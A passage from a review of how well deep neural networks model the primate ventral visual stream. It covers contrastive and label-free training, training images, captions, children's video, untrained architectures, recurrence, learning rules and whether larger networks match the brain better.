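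The method depends on the choice of architecture as much as on the choice of task. Every network in the 2014 search was convolutional and hierarchical, so the search showed the effect of selecting for recognition only within that class. A very different kind of system might not develop the same representation when given the same task.

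## Does it matter what the network is trained to do, and on which images?

Infants and monkeys develop a working ventral stream without the million labelled photographs that the best networks of 2014 trained on. If brain-like features require labels, these networks may describe the adult visual cortex, but they can't explain how it develops.

For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants while they looked at 36 pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The final sample had 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. At two months, activity patterns in the ventral cortex already grouped the pictures by category and separated animate from inanimate things, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour, elongation and compactness. The correlation between ventral activity patterns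 and a simple animate–inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

Two-month-olds don't know any words, so naming can't have produced these groups. O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with AlexNet, trained once with labels and once without. Both versions resembled the infants' ventral cortex, mostly in the networks' deeper layers. The study doesn't establish whether the infants learned the categories from two months of looking or whether much of the structure was there at birth, in which case evolution did part of what training does in a network.

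There is some evidence that the order of views in time can stand in for labels. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) linked changes in recognition after unlabelled visual experience to changes in IT neurons. So the adult visual system seems to learn without labels, at least to some extent.

### How contrastive training works

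Contrastive training is a form of self-supervised training in which the network learns to tell images apart. The version in Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, works like this:

1. The training program takes a photograph and makes five altered copies by cropping it, rescaling it and shifting its colours.
2. The network turns each copy into a list of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. Each copy is then a point on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions.
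3. The program averages the five points, which gives a prototype for that photograph.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that the five points move closer to the prototype and further from the points of other recent images. A memory holds 4,096 of these.
5. The new points go into the memory, the oldest ones drop out, and the program moves on to other photographs.

Contrastive methods differ in the details, but a common form of the penalty is

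$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

$s_+$ is the similarity between two points from the same photograph, and each $s_k$ is the similarity to a point from another photograph. The similarity is 1 when two points coincide and 0 when their directions are perpendicular. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the penalty. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the memory holds only two other images, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.3. If the two copies of the photograph have a similarity of 0.3, the penalty is 0.76. If training raises that similarity to 0.8, the penalty drops to 0.008.

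Both halves of this objective are necessary. Without the push away from other images, the network could get a perfect score by giving every photograph the same 128 numbers.

The network is trained without category labels, and the objective pushes two photographs of different beagles apart, like any other two photographs. They still end up fairly close, because the features that survive cropping and colour changes are largely features that beagles share. Konkle and Alvarez checked this by labelling each image according to its 200 nearest neighbours in the network's output. This method picked the right one of 1,000 categories 37 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for an untrained network and 59 per cent for the same architecture trained with labels.

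### Matching the ventral stream without labels

In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had no deep network trained without labels to test. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019) later tested such networks in *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*. They trained one architecture, ResNet-18, on several label-free tasks and tested it on the Majaj and Hong recordings from macaques.

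The choice of task strongly affected how well networks predicted IT. Networks trained on tasks about a single image predicted V4 well but not IT. These tasks included colouring in a greyscale photograph, estimating depth and working out how two patches of a photograph had been arranged. Networks trained to arrange many images relative to one another, as contrastive methods do, predicted both areas well. The best method, Local Aggregation, did slightly better than training with labels. It pulls each image towards its close neighbours and away from more distant ones.

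The fuller version of this work, *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2021), reports that contrastive methods equalled or exceeded the best supervised networks in several areas of the ventral stream, and that the order of the layers still followed the anatomy. Weaker methods included an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video.

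Labels still helped networks match primate behaviour. The errors of the best label-free network of 2019 resembled those of people and monkeys less than a supervised network's errors did. Adding labels for 3 per cent of the training images, about 36,000, closed much of the gap. Zhuang and colleagues compare this training to infancy, when a child looks at the world for months before hearing names for some of the things in it.

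Konkle and Alvarez found much the same in human fMRI, using AlexNet with and without labels. One dataset had eight items at five orientations, and the other had 72 inanimate objects. The researchers fitted a regression for each voxel and then compared the predicted distances between images with the measured ones. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance for each kind of training:

| Images | Region | Without labels | With labels |
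|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at several orientations | Early visual areas | 88 | 82 |
| | Posterior object areas | 84 | 91 |
| | Anterior object areas | 94 | 87 |
| 72 inanimate objects | Early visual areas | 74 | 65 |
| | Posterior object areas | 47 | 41 |
| | Anterior object areas | 32 | 28 |

The supervised networks were never significantly better than the self-supervised ones after correction for multiple comparisons. Equally important, both kinds of training left about 70 per cent of the explainable variance in the anterior areas unexplained (bottom row), and newer contrastive methods with much better recognition did not close the gap. Konkle and Alvarez suspect that all these networks fail to capture something about overall shape.

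The parity between the supervised and contrastive networks also depends partly on the regression. With plain RSA, the supervised network matched the anterior areas better for the objects at several orientations, though parity held in the other comparisons. The contrastive network seems to have contained the right information about orientation but in the wrong proportions.

*A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* supports the main result. It compared two versions of the larger network ResNet-50 on human fMRI, and the contrastive one did as well or somewhat better in several areas. In *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT*, Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard methods may teach a network to ignore too much. If training treats left and right crops of an image as the same thing,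 for example, the network may learn to discard position. They instead trained the features to change in an orderly way when the image changes, which improved the match with IT.

### What if the task is something else entirely?

Tasks are hard to compare because networks trained on different tasks usually also differ in architecture and training images. Taskonomy, a computer vision project, avoids this by providing 4.5 million images labelled for 23 tasks and a separate ResNet-50 trained on each task. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) used these networks to predict the responses of single neurons in two macaques, 342 in V1 and 202 in V4.

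For V4, networks trained to name the type of scene did best, with a test correlation of 0.412, followed by those trained to name the object, with 0.409. The next best were trained on tasks involving three-dimensional shape, such as finding points on a surface that remain recognisable from other viewpoints. Networks trained to find edges or keypoints in the flat image did no better than an untrained network.

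The training task mattered much less for V1 than for V4. Networks trained to estimate depth, divide up the flat image or label each pixel with its category all gave correlations of about 0.69 in V1. Cadena and colleagues put the tasks into four groups and measured how much of the gap between the untrained network and the best group each one closed. Every group closed at least 74 per cent of the gap in V1, but the tasks about the flat image closed only 16 per cent of it in V4.

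How well a training task does can depend heavily on the visual area. Labelling each pixel was among the best tasks for V1 but reached only 0.374 in V4, although it involves the same kind of category knowledge as naming objects. Cadena and colleagues suggest that this is because the network had to preserve the exact outlines of objects into its later layers, whereas V4 neurons tolerate some shift in position.

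The evidence that V4 is an area for categorisation is mixed. The differences between tasks are small, and pairs of tasks always predicted the neurons better than either task alone, so a network trained on shape could add something to one trained to name objects. However, combining the two naming tasks, for scenes and for objects, gave 0.432, almost the best result for any pair, and adding a third task improved it by only 0.4 per cent on average. Categorisation alone could therefore account for most of what the other tasks contributed.

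Even the best of these networks accounted for only 12.5 per cent of the explainable variance in V4, compared with about 50 per cent in V1. The experimenters showed the images without a gap between them, so traces of the previous image probably added variation that no model of single images could predict. The comparison of 23 tasks did not include contrastive training, but when Cadena and colleagues tested a contrastive network separately, it predicted V4 about as well as a ResNet-50 trained to name objects in the same photographs.

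### Which images?

Whatever their architecture, all the networks that Cadena and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, predicted V4 better than the best Taskonomy network. The monkeys had been looking at greyscale photographs from ImageNet, so networks trained on that collection had an advantage that may have little to do with the brain. This makes the apparently large effect of training data hard to interpret.

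Konkle and Alvarez varied the images more directly. They kept the architecture and the contrastive objective the same, and trained networks on a different set of object photographs, on scenes, on faces, or on a mixture of all three. On average, the correlation with the brain changed by less than 0.044. Only the network trained on faces alone was clearly worse, mainly for the objects at several orientations. Surprisingly, for the 72 inanimate objects, even this network matched the anterior areas as well as the ImageNet-trained network did.

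In the largest controlled comparison, by contrast, the choice of training images had the strongest and most consistent effect on how well networks matched brain activity. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, tested 224 networks against human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset. To separate the possible causes, they compared sets of networks that differed in one respect and were otherwise as similar as possible. Convolutional networks and transformers matched the fMRI data nearly equally well despite their very different structures, and so did networks with different objectives.

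These two results conflict less than they seem to. Konkle and Alvarez tested their networks on a few dozen isolated objects, while the Natural Scenes Dataset contains complex photographs, which are more likely to reveal the limits of a narrow set of training images. The effect of training images was also largest only relative to the effects of architecture and objective, which were small. Many of the 224 networks predicted brain responses about equally well although their representations clearly differed, which led Conwell and colleagues to suspect that the usual scoring methods are too flexible. Such flexibility could hide real effects of the objective.

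Training on more images does not necessarily make a network a better model of visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs with others trained on 1.8 million pictures of places, 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images. The ImageNet networks predicted neurons' responses best. The content of the images may matter more than their number. For example, the network in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained on ImageNet without labels, developed units selective for faces, scenes and written words, but very few for bodies, to which human visual cortex devotes large areas. This is probably because ImageNet has too little variety in poses and social situations.

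### Does language add anything?

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, applies contrastive learning to photographs and their captions. One network processes the photograph, another processes the text, and training makes their outputs similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for other pairs. A caption can describe relations and events ("a man feeding a horse") that a single category label leaves out.

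*Better models of human high-level visual cortex* (Wang, Kay and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP predicted human high-level visual areas significantly better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The CLIP-trained network explained up to 79 per cent of the variance in individual voxels. But it had trained on 400 million image-text pairs, hundreds of times more images than ImageNet contains. Wang and colleagues ran further comparisons to control for the size and diversity of the data, and concluded that language and data both contribute to the improvement.

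Conwell and colleagues disagree that language explains most of CLIP's advantage. They compared networks with the same architecture, trained on the same 15 million photographs with or without captions. The two kinds of network predicted the brain almost equally well, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from CLIP's images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* complicates this account too, since it found that neither captions nor extra data helped when the training set was 400 million captioned images.

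Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that language helps in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*. They gave a large language model, a network trained only on text, captions that people had written for photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The model's numerical representations of the captions predicted brain responses to the photographs, and representations of whole captions predicted them better than representations of the separate words. The researchers then trained vision networks to produce the caption representations from the photographs alone. These networks matched the brain better than many leading vision models trained on far more data.

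The amount of data can't explain that result, but the result doesn't show that the visual cortex learns from language. The captions were written by people who looked at the pictures and picked out what mattered to them, so a caption summarizes what human vision extracts from a scene. A network could benefit from that summary even if the visual system formed without words, as it must have in macaques. So far, the evidence that captions are a good training target is stronger than the evidence that language itself is the reason.

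### Learning from a child's view

ImageNet is also an odd substitute for visual experience. Its photographs are sharp, well framed and unrelated to one another, whereas children see a blurred, continuous stream of the same few rooms and people. Zhuang and colleagues still got brain-like representations from contrastive training on head-camera video from children, though the match was somewhat weaker than with ImageNet.

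Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, designed an objective for this kind of video. Their network, ZWM, receives one full frame and 10 per cent of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, and the visible patches of the later frame show how they have moved. To do this well, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together. Training uses no labels and no pairs of images whose representations must be pushed apart.

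The researchers trained ZWM on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children between about five months and five years old, which is roughly three months of waking life. For comparison they used V-JEPA2, a network that fills in hidden parts of a video as abstract features instead of pixels. The scores below are noise-corrected correlations for each network's best layer, from macaque electrodes and human fMRI:

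| Network | Training video | Macaque V1 | Macaque V4 | Macaque IT | Human V1 | Human V4 | Human high ventral areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, 170 million weights | children's | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| ZWM, 1 billion weights | children's | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| ZWM, 1 billion weights | large and varied | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
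| V-JEPA2, 300 million weights | children's | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| V-JEPA2, 300 million weights | large and varied | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

When training switched from large and varied video to children's video, V-JEPA2's score in the higher areas fell by 10.4 per cent, while the scores of the two sizes of ZWM fell by only 2.1 and 1.5 per cent. Aw and colleagues emphasise this robustness, which shows that a few hundred hours of ordinary, unlabelled experience can be enough for a high score.

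The table is weaker evidence that ZWM's objective is the right one. V-JEPA2 scored highest in the higher areas when it trained on its usual video. When both trained on children's video, the smaller ZWM averaged 0.97 in those areas and V-JEPA2 averaged 0.96. Many of the human scores are above 1, so the estimated noise ceiling was too low. In macaque IT, all the scores fall between 0.87 and 0.93. These networks had similar neural predictivity even though they differed greatly in what they could do. Trained on children's video, ZWM predicted the outcome of simple physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another, almost perfectly, while V-JEPA2 mostly failed.

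ZWM's objective did affect how well its different layers matched the brain. The match with higher visual areas peaked in the middle of the network and declined towards the end, probably because the last layers have to produce pixels. In V-JEPA2, the match kept rising until late in the network.

### Was the brain optimised for object recognition?

Label-free training greatly weakens the 2014 argument that selection for recognition shaped IT. If a network trained to tell images apart predicts IT as well as one trained on recognition, the match can't show that recognition, rather than some more general aim, shaped the brain. Konkle and Alvarez propose that the aim is a compressed description of the visual world that keeps every view distinct, with categories as a by-product.

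Someone who favours recognition can reasonably reply that contrastive training is less neutral than it sounds. Researchers decide that cropping and colour changes leave an image "the same", which is close to telling the network what an object's identity is. ImageNet's photographers also helped by putting one object near the middle of the frame. On this view, contrastive learning is an easy way to acquire recognition without labels, and recognition may still be the reason evolution favoured it. The scores can't rule this out, because what a system learns from can differ from the purpose it serves.

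But networks also do well when trained on scenes and on children's video, where nobody framed the objects, which makes it harder to credit everything to hidden labels. ZWM doesn't even train the network to ignore changes. The safest reading is that many different objectives, trained on varied natural images, reach about the same level of neural predictivity, and that none of them has a clear claim to be the brain's own. Almost any objective works for V1, but learning to colour in photographs was not enough to predict IT well, and learning to find edges did not help predict V4.

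*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers a reason why such different objectives score alike. The study looked for patterns of activity that recur across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that these shared patterns were also the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its RSA score. If these findings hold, the scores mostly measure what nearly all well-trained networks have in common. That would support the idea that different systems converge on some of the same features, but weaken the case that the objective determines the representation, since the parts that depend on the objective contribute little to the match.

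## How much of the match comes from architecture and not from training?

Networks trained on very different tasks may match the visual cortex about equally well because they have similar architectures. Most of them are built from layers of local filters and pooling, and the ventral stream is organized in roughly the same way. If this architecture produces most of the match, training contributes less than the match scores of trained networks suggest.

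A convolutional network uses the same filter at every position, but each patch of cortex has its own synapses. The blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (xcorr, 2021) argues that this weight sharing is a crude approximation of early vision.

### Networks with random weights

The natural control is to score the same network before training, when its filters are still random. If the images, the mapping and the test stay the same, any difference in score comes from what the filters learned.

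An untrained network can't name anything, but it can still predict neurons, because the regression does learn. Take a neuron that fires only when the left of two pixels is bright (1) and the right one is dark (0). No weighted sum of the two pixels reproduces this. A sum that is correct when neither pixel or only one of them is bright must give 1 when both are bright, and the neuron gives 0. Now take a unit with random weights of 0.8 on the left pixel and −1.1 on the right, and a threshold at zero:

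$$\max(0,\; 0.8\,a - 1.1\,b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of the left and right pixels. The unit gives 0.8 for the neuron's preferred pattern and 0 for the other three, so a regression weight of 1.25 reproduces the neuron's responses exactly. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, one random filter in eight has the right form, with a positive left weight and a negative right weight at least as large. A layer with 64 filters would have about eight of them. More complicated neurons need rarer filters, and a wider layer is more likely to include them.

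Pooling also helps an untrained network match the cortex, because it works even when the filters are poor. The untrained score therefore measures both the architecture and the fitted mapping, and is the proper baseline for a trained network.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared IT with two versions of AlexNet, one trained with labels and one trained without them. They concluded that architecture contributed more to the match than learned weights. However, the later paper *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that random filters were enough only for the early areas, and only in sufficiently complex networks. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine architectures on human IT responses to 62 object images.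 All nine predicted these responses well once they had been trained and then fitted to brain data.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested whether untrained networks share the same features as trained ones, using randomly initialized versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks had far more structure in common than expected by chance, but this structure differed strongly from what trained networks share. Features that recurred across untrained networks also predicted IT no better than less common features did. So architecture produces shared features, but apparently not the ones that make trained networks resemble IT.

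### How good can a random network get?

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025) make the best-known case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. They tested dozens of wide, randomly initialised networks on recordings from monkeys and humans. In the successful ones, which were convolutional, pooling shrank the spatial map while the number of filters grew very large. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, these networks came strikingly close to classic pretrained models but did not fully match them.

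Some of this is expected from the two-pixel example, since a wider layer gives the regression more features to choose from. But width can't be the whole explanation, because the same changes helped other kinds of architecture much less. Local filters and pooling must make the extra random features more useful. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude only that structure alone "can help to explain" the match.

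*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports an even higher score for random weights. An evolutionary search selected convolutional architectures by their brain scores, and the best ones outscored pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. However, this selection means that neural data shaped the networks, even though their weights were untrained. The 2014 search also used random filters, and selection accounted for much of the match there too.

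Untrained convolutional networks also tend to match the visual cortex better than untrained transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in the first layer, so it has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions. Two convolutional families, ResNet and EfficientNet, had high neural scores before training, while transformers started lower and needed more data before their scores began to rise.

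Convolution alone doesn't explain this head start, because ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, also started low. This may be because its design borrows from transformers, including an initial step that cuts the image into separate patches.

Architecture also affected how much the objective mattered. A small transformer needed many more training steps to reach a given score with labels than with self-supervised training. ResNet-50 improved at a similar pace with either method. Researchers who tested only ResNets could therefore conclude that the objective hardly matters, without seeing that this depends on the architecture.

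### Do untrained networks beat trained ones at V1?

Some studies have reported that untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared networks with human fMRI data using RSA, and the untrained network scored 0.053 while the trained one scored 0.022. According to a revision note, the result depends on how the data are analysed.

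Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the untrained network's closer match to V1 to a step in preparing the fMRI data. If each voxel's average response stays in the data, all the activity patterns share a common profile, and images that drive V1 strongly produce patterns more like that profile. The distances between images then mostly reflect how strong each response was. The untrained network's distances also depended heavily on overall response strength, more than the trained network's did, so they agreed better with the brain's.

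The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's, in two fMRI datasets. A positive number means the untrained network did better.

| Scoring method | THINGS-fMRI | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, voxel averages left in | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, voxels normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Ridge regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

Regression avoids the problem because adding a constant to a voxel's response only changes the constant in the fitted formula. RSA was also sensitive to how the untrained control network was set up. In one person's data, switching a normalisation step from its default settings to averages from real images changed the untrained network's score by 0.047 in RSA but only 0.002 in regression.

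Training therefore seems to help at V1, but not by much. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, regression gave correlations of 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A much simpler model, which used only the brightness and contrast of each part of the image, reached 0.417, so a good V1 score may require neither training nor convolution. The network was small and trained on 8,000 tiny photographs, however, and better V1 models may well do more than track brightness and contrast. Under the dataset's standard normalisation, six larger networks trained on ImageNet also matched V1 better than their untrained versions.

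### Adding recurrence

Most networks in these comparisons are feedforward, meaning signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. The cortex also has many recurrent connections, which send signals back to earlier areas or between neurons in the same area.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested whether recurrent connections matter in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*. They collected images that primates recognised well but feedforward networks got wrong. In macaque IT, the activity needed to identify the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for control images that the monkeys recognised equally well. Ordinary feedforward networks predicted these late responses poorly.

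Shallow recurrent networks and very deep feedforward ones both predicted the late responses better. This makes sense because running one layer five times resembles passing the signal through five layers with identical weights. The delay is good evidence that IT needs extra processing for difficult images, but weaker evidence that only a recurrent system could arrive at the same representation.

CORnet-S, a recurrent network from the same research group, has four stages that stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a linear decoder for behaviour. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey, reports that it had the best Brain-Score result of its time. Gokce and Schrimpf trained it on different amounts of data. Recurrence made learning more efficient, so CORnet-S scored higher than convolutional networks and transformers when data were scarce, but its lead faded as the data increased.

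Even the recurrent networks greatly simplify the cortex. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* describes the related CORnet-R as having recurrence only within areas, with no feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

### Building in V1 and a cortical map

*Simulating a primary visual cortex at the front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) describes VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a fixed model of V1. The V1 model has edge filters with properties taken from published V1 data, and it adds random noise to imitate the variability of neurons. Only the layers after it learn from labelled photographs.

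VOneNets were more robust to noise, blur and tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, but slightly less accurate on clean photographs. The researchers built V1-like features into the V1 front end, so it isn't evidence that training produces them. It is less clear whether the front end also improves the match with later areas. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest trying it because it might give higher neural scores with less computation.

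Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, added several V1 mechanisms to convolutional networks, including centre–surround antagonism, in which light around a neuron's preferred spot reduces its response. The leading V1 models of the time scored well because they were trained on heavily altered images, but they still missed some properties that come from V1's circuitry.

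Networks also usually lack a physical layout. In the cortex, neurons that respond to similar things tend to lie close together. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Margalit and colleagues (2024) reproduced this arrangement with a topographic network called TDANN. They gave every unit a position on a flat sheet and trained the network without labels, adding a penalty when neighbouring units responded differently. According to Stanford, the V1-like layer developed pinwheels, where preferred edge orientations rotate around a point, and a later layer developed clusters for categories such as faces and places.

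An ordinary network can't reproduce these maps, because its units have no positions on a sheet. But giving units positions did not improve the usual neural score, which uses linear regression from network to brain. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, found that this score barely distinguished TDANN from networks without the spatial penalty. When they ran the regression from brain to network, the difference was clearer, and networks with an intermediate penalty scored higher. The usual score may therefore have missed a real improvement.

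Whether this result counts as an effect of architecture is also debatable. The sheet is part of the architecture, but an extra term in the objective pushes neighbouring units to respond alike.

### Does the brain need to learn by backpropagation?

Nearly all trained networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how each weight affects the penalty by starting at the output and moving backwards through the layers. If $\delta_l$ is the error signal for the units in layer $l$, then

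$$\delta_l = f'(z_l) \odot \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{l+1}$ contains the weights that carried signals forward from layer $l$, and $\top$ means the calculation uses them in reverse. The factor $f'(z_l)$ is the slope of each unit's output at its current input, and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. In the brain, a synapse carries signals in one direction, and neuroscientists know of no way for a separate return path to copy its strength.

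In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation in human fMRI and MEG recordings. They used regressions to predict the recordings from the error signals of DINOv3, a self-supervised transformer, and from its ordinary activity. If the brain used something like backpropagation, error signals for the last layers should appear first and those for earlier layers later, each in the corresponding visual area.

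The error signals predicted brain responses beyond what the network's ordinary activity explained, but their timing and location did not follow the expected order. In MEG, the error signals for all layers peaked at the same time as the last layer's ordinary activity. In fMRI, the error signals for late layers best matched areas near V1, and those for earlier layers matched areas further along the visual pathway. Ordinary activity showed the expected order in both time and space.

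This is evidence against a simple layer-by-layer version of backpropagation in the brain, although the fMRI trend was weak (a correlation of −0.27 between an area's distance from V1 and its best layer). The participants were looking at pictures, and nobody measured whether their synapses changed. MEG and fMRI also can't measure learning signals at individual synapses. An error signal might predict brain activity for another reason, for example because images that are hard for the network also hold people's attention longer.

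If the brain does not use backpropagation, some other learning rule must be able to produce similar features. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, tested one based on predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts its input and learns from the errors. They trained networks on videos, and each level learned to distinguish the correct prediction of what came next from wrong ones. In the main version, error signals could not pass between levels.

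The researchers used RSA with fitted weights to compare this version with two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, in seven visual regions. It did significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The untrained version did no better than PredNet, an older predictive network that all the trained versions beat in every region. So this match depended on training as well as architecture.

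The standard networks had trained on labelled photographs, so the better control for the learning rule is the same predictive network trained with ordinary backpropagation. That version also matched the brain well, which suggests that a high score doesn't require sending errors through the whole network.

The learning was not fully brain-like, however, because the network still calculated gradients within each level and needed examples from other times for contrast. A version closer to classic predictive coding, which subtracted each prediction from the input and dropped the contrast, did well in early visual areas but much worse in higher ones. The results therefore support this network's training method more than predictive coding in general.

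Leutenegger compared four learning rules in a small convolutional network. The trained versions had indistinguishable scores in the object-selective region LOC, but all scored below 0.01, which left little room for a difference. With regression at V1, backpropagation scored higher than all three alternatives. It also reached 75 per cent accuracy on its task, against 57 per cent for the best alternative, so the gap in V1 scores may reflect how much each network had learned.

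### What this means for the strong claim

Kazemian and colleagues' networks had no objective and no training data, so their result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that objective, data and scale determine the representation. But it mainly undermines the evidence for that idea. If a random network scores nearly as high as a trained one, the trained network's score is weak evidence of what training did. The two networks may still have different representations, and the comparison of 79 untrained architectures suggests that they do.

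The head start that some convolutional networks get from their architecture matters most when experience is limited. Even if the gap closes with enough data, an infant's visual system has to work long before it has seen as much as a huge image collection contains. An explanation of how the brain develops therefore has to include its starting structure.

The claim that objective, data and scale produce brain-like representations is easier to reconcile with the results on recurrence and layout if it covers only which features a system represents, and not when those features appear or where they sit in the tissue. This is narrower than claiming that the brain and the network process images in the same way.

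The local learning results support the strong claim, since two quite different ways of adjusting the weights led to similar matches. But both versions had the same architecture, so the comparison does not test whether architecture matters. The best evidence that the match does not depend on architecture comes from Conwell and colleagues, who found that trained transformers match human fMRI nearly as well as convolutional networks do, despite starting without the same preference for nearby pixels.

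## Do larger and better-trained networks match the brain better?

The 2014 experiments found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. This suggested that every advance in computer vision should also produce a better model of the visual cortex, so neuroscientists could leave much of their modelling to engineers. Engineers have since built networks with billions of weights and trained them on billions of images, and a few networks now name the objects in ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do. If scale helps to make a representation brain-like, these networks should match the brain better than anything available in 2014.

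Researchers disagree about whether larger and better-trained networks match the brain better. Some found that the match gets worse in the most accurate networks, some that it levels off, and some that it keeps improving.

### A trend that reversed

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, looked up the scores of 104 networks on the Brain-Score website for three sets of IT recordings. In all three, networks had become worse at predicting IT as they became more accurate on ImageNet. An early sign of this had appeared in the original Brain-Score data, where accuracy and IT predictivity had a correlation of 0.92 overall but a weaker one among the best networks.

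Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the best scores on the Majaj and Hong recordings rose until networks could name about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, then fell as accuracy increased further. At the peak, the best-scoring networks explained roughly half of the variance in IT.

Both papers also used IT recordings from patches of cortex that respond strongly to faces. Two macaques each saw 14 photographs many times, with their gaze on a different point each time, so the experimenters could map which parts of the picture drove each neuron. In the 2023 study, 135 networks showed the same trade-off between accuracy and predictivity on these recordings. Neither training without labels nor training on images altered to cause mistakes made a difference.

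Linsley and colleagues' 2025 analysis used several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library of computer vision models with standardised code. About 30 per cent of them matched human accuracy on ImageNet, and four exceeded it. The trend turned negative again after TResNet, a 2020 network. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, predicted IT only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. Below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data predicted IT better. Above it, none of the design choices the researchers examined, including the number of weights, the kind of architecture and the diversity of the training images, explained the differences.

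Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks have learned to use features that primates don't, such as background textures. As evidence, they compare the networks with maps of the image regions that people find important, and show that retraining networks on those maps makes them better at predicting IT responses.

The reversal is less clear than the titles of the two papers suggest. The trend lines follow the best network at each level of accuracy, so a few unusual networks can shape them. VOneGRCNN-52e, the network at the turning point on Brain-Score, combines the fixed V1 front end of the VOneNets with recurrent connections, and its designers were trying to improve neural predictivity. Engineers built most of the more accurate networks only to improve accuracy, so part of the fall may reflect a lack of effort to make those networks brain-like.

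The face-patch recordings have a weakness too. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that faces are not an ImageNet category, although many ImageNet photographs contain them. One of their examples also looks more like a plateau than a decline, because a small ConvNeXt with 74.3 per cent accuracy predicted these neurons as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9 per cent. But even a plateau means that ten more percentage points of accuracy did not improve the match.

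### Six hundred networks trained for the purpose

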